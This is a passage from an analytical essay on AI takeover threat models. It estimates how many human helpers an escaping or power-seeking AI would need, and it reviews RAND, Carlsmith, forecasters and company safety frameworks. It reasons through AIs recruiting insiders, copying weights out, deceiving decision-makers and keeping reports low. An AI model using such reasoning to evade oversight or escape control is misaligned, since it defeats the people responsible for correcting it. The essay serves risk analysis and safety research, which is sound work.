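| One helper | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 5,000 helpers | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |
| 50,000 helpers | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| One helper before any report | 9% | 24% |
| 5,000 helpers before any report | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

If nobody reports the AI, its better persuasion determines whether a plan that needs 5,000 people succeeds, but makes no difference to a plan that needs one helper. If people do report it, better persuasion matters only for the one-helper plan. The finding that AI is three times as effective as professional fundraisers is compatible with every row of the table.

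### What no experiment has measured

No experiment here tested whether an AI could persuade people to commit a serious crime or help it escape human control. Akbulut and colleagues explain that inducing real harm would be unethical, so they used invented charities, funds and supplements and told participants the truth afterwards. A small donation or a risky bet with a bonus stands in for the harmful act. People who would sign a petition for a chatbot might refuse to steal a password for it, and how much compliance would fall is unknown.

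These experiments also don't measure the report rate, since paid participants discussing tax or charity have nothing to report, even if the chatbot misleads them. Reporting would be much easier to study ethically than serious crime. Companies already send their staff fake phishing emails and count how many people report them. With general consent from its staff, a company could have an AI ask employees to bend a rule in a harmless way, and count how many agreed, refused quietly or told someone. Even rough results would improve estimates for insider plans more than another experiment on political opinions.

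Researchers also don't know what happens when an AI talks to the same person for months. The ten-month follow-up measured only how much of the effect of a brief exchange remained. If each monthly conversation added 12.9 points and 40 per cent of the accumulated effect survived to the next month, the total just after a conversation would level off at 12.9/(1 − 0.4), or 21.5 points. But people might tire of the argument and stop responding, or come to trust the AI so much that each conversation had a larger effect than the last.

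### Small averages and rare responses

The effects are modest and mostly gone within a year, and they come from people whom researchers paid for their attention. This is a good reason to worry less about a takeover that depends on majority opinion, though a weaker one when the vote is close or when people already talk to the AI every day.

The average person's response to persuasion is weak evidence about plans that need only a few helpers, as scams show. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of them victims of trafficking. Workers contacted people in large numbers, asked about their jobs, families and savings, and dropped those who seemed poor or wary. They spent weeks winning the trust of the rest, then passed them to senior staff who took the money. How the average person responds to a stranger's message is a very poor guide to how much such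 an operation earns.

However, scammers look for lonely people with savings, while a takeover plan might need someone with access to a data centre. Suppose one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 190 million daily users is extremely susceptible, and one in 10,000 has a useful job. If the two are unrelated, 19,000 users are extremely susceptible, but only about two of them have a useful job. If training or suspicious colleagues make people in those jobs a tenth as likely to be extremely susceptible, probably no user is both. Rare responses are therefore most worrying for plans like Yudkowsky's single errand, which anyone could carry out.

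An AI would also have to find these people. If it asked all 190 million users for help and only one in a million reported it, that would produce 190 reports. If it first picked out the 19,000 through ordinary conversation and asked only them, the same report rate would give about a 2 per cent chance of any report, though people who received a direct request would probably report it more often. Not every report leads to action, either. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05 per cent of the people behind romance scams, although they would presumably pay more attention to an AI trying to escape its developers.

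## What published risk estimates and safety frameworks assume

Published estimates of AI risk rarely include the number of human collaborators a takeover would require. Readers can often infer a rough number from an author's description of what the AI would have to do. AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that would call for stronger precautions, also imply something about the number.

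### RAND's three routes to extinction

RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025, and its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They defined extinction as the death of every human, so a collapse of civilisation didn't qualify. They examined whether an AI could cause human extinction but not whether it would try.

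Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND looked at nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, because people are too numerous and too spread out. They could not rule out extinction by disease, but even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. They concluded that powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable, but admitted that it is unclear how AI would help to do this (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025).

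The researchers identified four things an AI would need to cause extinction. The first three are extinction as an objective, control over the physical systems that create the threat, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. The fourth is the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping and to avoid detection until it finished. Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any one of these would fail.

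RAND doesn't say how many people would have to help, and the number implied by its scenarios varies widely. For nuclear war, its researchers considered a government that deliberately gives AI a role in launch decisions, an AI that deceives the people who make those decisions, and an AI that gains unauthorised control. These routes would involve a few insiders, or perhaps none. But an AI could deceive all of these insiders and still not cause extinction, so persuasion has almost no effect on RAND's conclusion about nuclear weapons, although it could greatly affect whether a nuclear war happens.

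The climate scenario would require an industry to produce the gas. Vermeer compares the quantity needed with the world's yearly output of plastic, which suggests at least thousands of workers. Most of them could be unaware of the work's purpose, so the AI's main problem would be hiding it from inspectors. The AI would therefore gain more from a low rate of reporting than from a high rate of recruitment.

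The Sociable quotes the researchers as saying that, for disease, an AI would need either human assistance or "generally capable robotics". That counts against the claim that persuasion is always necessary, because an AI with good enough robots might not have to persuade anyone to help, though it would still have to avoid detection.

The requirement to survive without maintainers further limits the importance of persuasion, because an AI that met it would already have machines for most of the work it might otherwise recruit people to do. Such an AI is close to what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI.

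### Control before extinction

Critics of the RAND work replied that those who seize power seldom kill all their subjects. In 1940, German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the Netherlands surrendered. The critics think an AI could also gain control with a limited show of force, helped by propaganda and hired workers. It could then order a small part of the population to build weapons for use against everyone, perhaps under a false pretext, and would have no deadline.

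RAND asked how hard it would be to kill everyone, while its critics are mostly concerned with how hard it would be to make everyone obey. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing extinction directly, a 5 per cent chance of gaining control first, and a one in five chance of later killing everyone if it does gain control. The total chance of extinction would be about 1.1 per cent, and 1 percentage point of that would come from the AI gaining control first. RAND could therefore be right that causing extinction directly is very hard and still leave out most of the extinction risk.

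But the Rotterdam example makes control look easier than it would be for an AI. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and the occupiers then relied on Dutch officials to run the country. An AI would need its own equivalents of that army and those officials. Once it could threaten people, it would not need to persuade them, but it would depend on millions of them continuing to work. It would also have to learn to survive without human maintainers before it could safely kill them.

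Alvin Moon, a co-author of the extinction report, and fellow RAND researcher Benjamin Boudreaux have since modeled a more gradual outcome, in which AI could erode people's ability to shape their own future (RAND, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, 2026). The collaborators in that case would be the millions of people who hand over decisions to AI, and it would not have to recruit them.

### A chain of six premises

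*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), an older estimate, includes human help in a broader probability instead of estimating it separately. It divides the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand power | 65% |
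| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5 per cent. In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Both figures predate ChatGPT, so they are now more useful as an example of method than as a forecast.

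Carlsmith discusses human help mostly under the premise about disempowerment. He lists ways an AI could get people to work for it, including payment, promises, persuasion and threats. He separately lists broader social influence, such as lobbying, manipulating political debate and backing particular politicians or companies. He also lists hacking, money, computing power, automated factories and weapons as sources of power. He gives no number of helpers, and notes that the importance of human labour depends on the role people still have in the economy. The 40 per cent estimate therefore covers plans requiring any number of helpers, from none to millions.

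If the other five probabilities stayed the same and disempowerment were certain once AI systems began seeking power on this scale, the total would rise from 5 to about 13 per cent. Better persuasion at this stage could therefore multiply the estimate by at most two and a half. If disempowerment had only a 10 per cent chance, the total would fall to 1.3 per cent.

People also help at earlier stages. To explain why they would deploy risky systems, Carlsmith imagines chimpanzees clever enough to design vaccines, win elections and make their users a billion dollars. Some people would use them despite the danger, and rivals who refused would fall behind. He also thinks a misaligned AI might behave well in tests, or manipulate decision-makers, to get deployed. A more persuasive AI could therefore raise several of the probabilities in his estimate at once.

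He thinks people might well notice and stop AI systems that seek power, and that each serious incident could lead to recalls, new laws or international agreements. Reports from people an AI had tried to recruit would help with this, but he does not estimate how many there would be.

### Survival stories and rival forecasters

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne take the opposite approach in *AI Survival Stories* and describe four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If extremely powerful AI did arrive, it might have no goal that led it to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any systems with such a goal. Humanity is destroyed only if all four protections fail. If each has a 50 per cent chance of working when those before it have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5^4, or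 6.25 per cent. It rises to 66 per cent if each protection's chance of working is 10 per cent, and falls to 0.01 per cent if it is 90 per cent.

The three philosophers deliberately don't consider how an AI would destroy humanity, so they give no separate probability for human help. The number of human allies an AI would need still affects their calculation. They call an AI extremely powerful only if it has the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. If threatening humanity's survival took thousands of knowing allies, an AI would have to be more capable to qualify, and scientific barriers would be more likely to prevent such an AI from being built. A larger number of allies would also give people more chances to detect the plan. Someone who began by giving each protection a 50 per cent chance of working, then raised the figure for detection to 90 per cent, would cut their estimate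 of the chance of destruction from 6.25 to 1.25 per cent.

Cappelen and colleagues mention persuasion mainly as a way future AI systems might save humanity, by convincing people to ban more powerful ones. Their definition of destruction includes extinction, near-extinction and a loss of personal autonomy. If AI systems hold political control but leave people largely free in their private lives, the calculation counts that as survival. A takeover of that kind would depend on millions of people going along with it.

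In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics to discuss why they disagreed. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mostly people with strong records in forecasting competitions, put it at 0.12 per cent. These figures cover every step from building the AI to the catastrophe, so a reader can't tell from them how many human collaborators either group assumed.

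*AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*, a scenario on the website TakeOverBench, gives persuasion a central role. The site claims that takeovers like this become possible once AI systems have a certain set of dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't specify how many people the AI would need to recruit. Without that number, the claim is hard to turn into a probability, since the same capabilities might make it easy to recruit one helper and almost impossible to recruit 5,000.

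### One persuasive ability, two risk figures

Suppose two forecasters, Anna and Ben, both expect that for every nine people who agree to help a future AI take over, one will report it. They assume that a single report ends the plan, and they put the chance that everything else the AI needs will work out at 20 per cent. Anna thinks the AI needs one knowing ally, such as an engineer who copies it to an outside server. Ben thinks it needs 50, to run the buildings, the money and the machines.

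Anna's estimate is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 per cent. Ben's is 0.2 × 0.9^50, or 0.10 per cent. Anna's estimate is about 175 times Ben's, a slightly larger ratio than that between the Forecasting Research Institute's two groups. Those groups may have disagreed for different reasons, but a disagreement about how many collaborators a takeover requires could by itself produce a gap that large.

Suppose a new experiment convinces both Anna and Ben that the AI would get 18 agreements for every report instead of nine. Anna's estimate rises from 18 to 18.9 per cent, and Ben's from 0.10 to 1.3 per cent. Both increases are about one percentage point, but Ben's estimate is now 13 times as high, while Anna's has hardly changed.

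Evidence about robots could affect Ben's estimate even more. If he learned that machines could replace 40 of the 50 allies, and still expected nine agreements per report, his estimate would rise to 7 per cent. A study of which jobs the AI needs people to do might therefore do more to settle their dispute than another persuasion experiment.

### What company thresholds would detect

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. The definition covers misuse by people, but an AI with its own goals could use the same ability.

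A threshold like this works best for detecting influence over large numbers of people. Experiments such as those by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measure average effects. These matter for a close vote or a large recruitment campaign, but they are of little use for predicting how an AI would influence rare, highly susceptible people or an official it spends months trying to win over.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion as a category of risk. It rated the risk as critical if a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. An AI able to win over several chosen insiders might have reached that level, because doing so takes very reliable persuasion. But an AI could fall far short of that level and still find one willing stranger among thousands.

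In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political uses of its products, and investigations of misuse. It also considered many of the challenges to be ones that society as a whole would have to solve. The revised framework was meant for risks that are severe and either sudden or irreversible, among other conditions.

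Those reasons are stronger for mass persuasion, which usually takes time and gives opponents a chance to respond, than for a plan that depends on one insider. An employee could copy a model to an outside server in an afternoon, and the company might never get the copy back. Restrictions on political campaigning would not prevent this, and a misaligned AI would have no reason to respect them.

OpenAI continued to track biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, but not for persuasion. Tracking these capabilities can still help developers notice when an AI needs fewer people. An AI that can break into a server may not need an administrator to let it in, and one that can do its developers' research may work with fewer of them watching. In the earlier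 example of a plan that needed 1,000 allies, cutting that number to 100 raised the chance of success far more than doubling the conversion rate did.

Frameworks without a persuasion threshold are therefore more useful against a takeover than they may seem. They are most likely to miss an AI that still needs a few insiders and is good at persuading them to help, because it might not cross any threshold for hacking or research. The experts in FAR.AI's survey did not agree on which insider scenario was the most dangerous.

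The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by an international group of experts, covers loss of control more broadly. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the experts judge that present systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, Axios reports, AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

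Persuasion is not on that list, but several of the listed abilities would make recruitment easier or less necessary. An AI that hides its actions well gives people less to report, and one with direct access to equipment needs fewer people to operate it. The list could therefore help detect a growing danger however many collaborators the AI needed, but it doesn't show how far each ability would have to improve. That would depend partly on whether the AI needed one person or a whole workforce.

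### Stated and inferred numbers

None of these accounts specifies how many human collaborators a takeover would require. The table's column on human help summarises what each account states, and the last two columns are inferences.

| Source | Outcome | Stated role of human help | Inferred number | Inferred weight on persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's extinction report, from Scientific American and The Sociable | Extinction | One of four requirements | From none to thousands or more, falling to zero by the end | Small for nuclear war, larger where robots are lacking |
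| RAND's critics | Control, possibly followed by extinction | An AI could hire people or command them | Millions who obey | Larger before the AI gains control than after |
| Carlsmith | Permanent disempowerment | One of many sources of power | From none to millions | Spread across several premises |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy | Left aside | Any | Hidden in the chances of scientific barriers and detection |
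| Forecasting Research Institute | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | Not separated in the headline forecasts | Unknown | Unknown |
| TakeOverBench | Takeover | Central to the scenario | Unknown | Large |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Severe harm through manipulation | People change their beliefs and behaviour | Thousands to millions | Large |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Severe harm | Persuasion handled outside the framework | Few or none | Small |
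| Anthropic, 2025 | Catastrophic harm | No persuasion threshold | Few or none | Small |
| International AI Safety Report 2026, from Axios | Loss of control | Not among the missing abilities listed | Any | Indirect, through secrecy and access |
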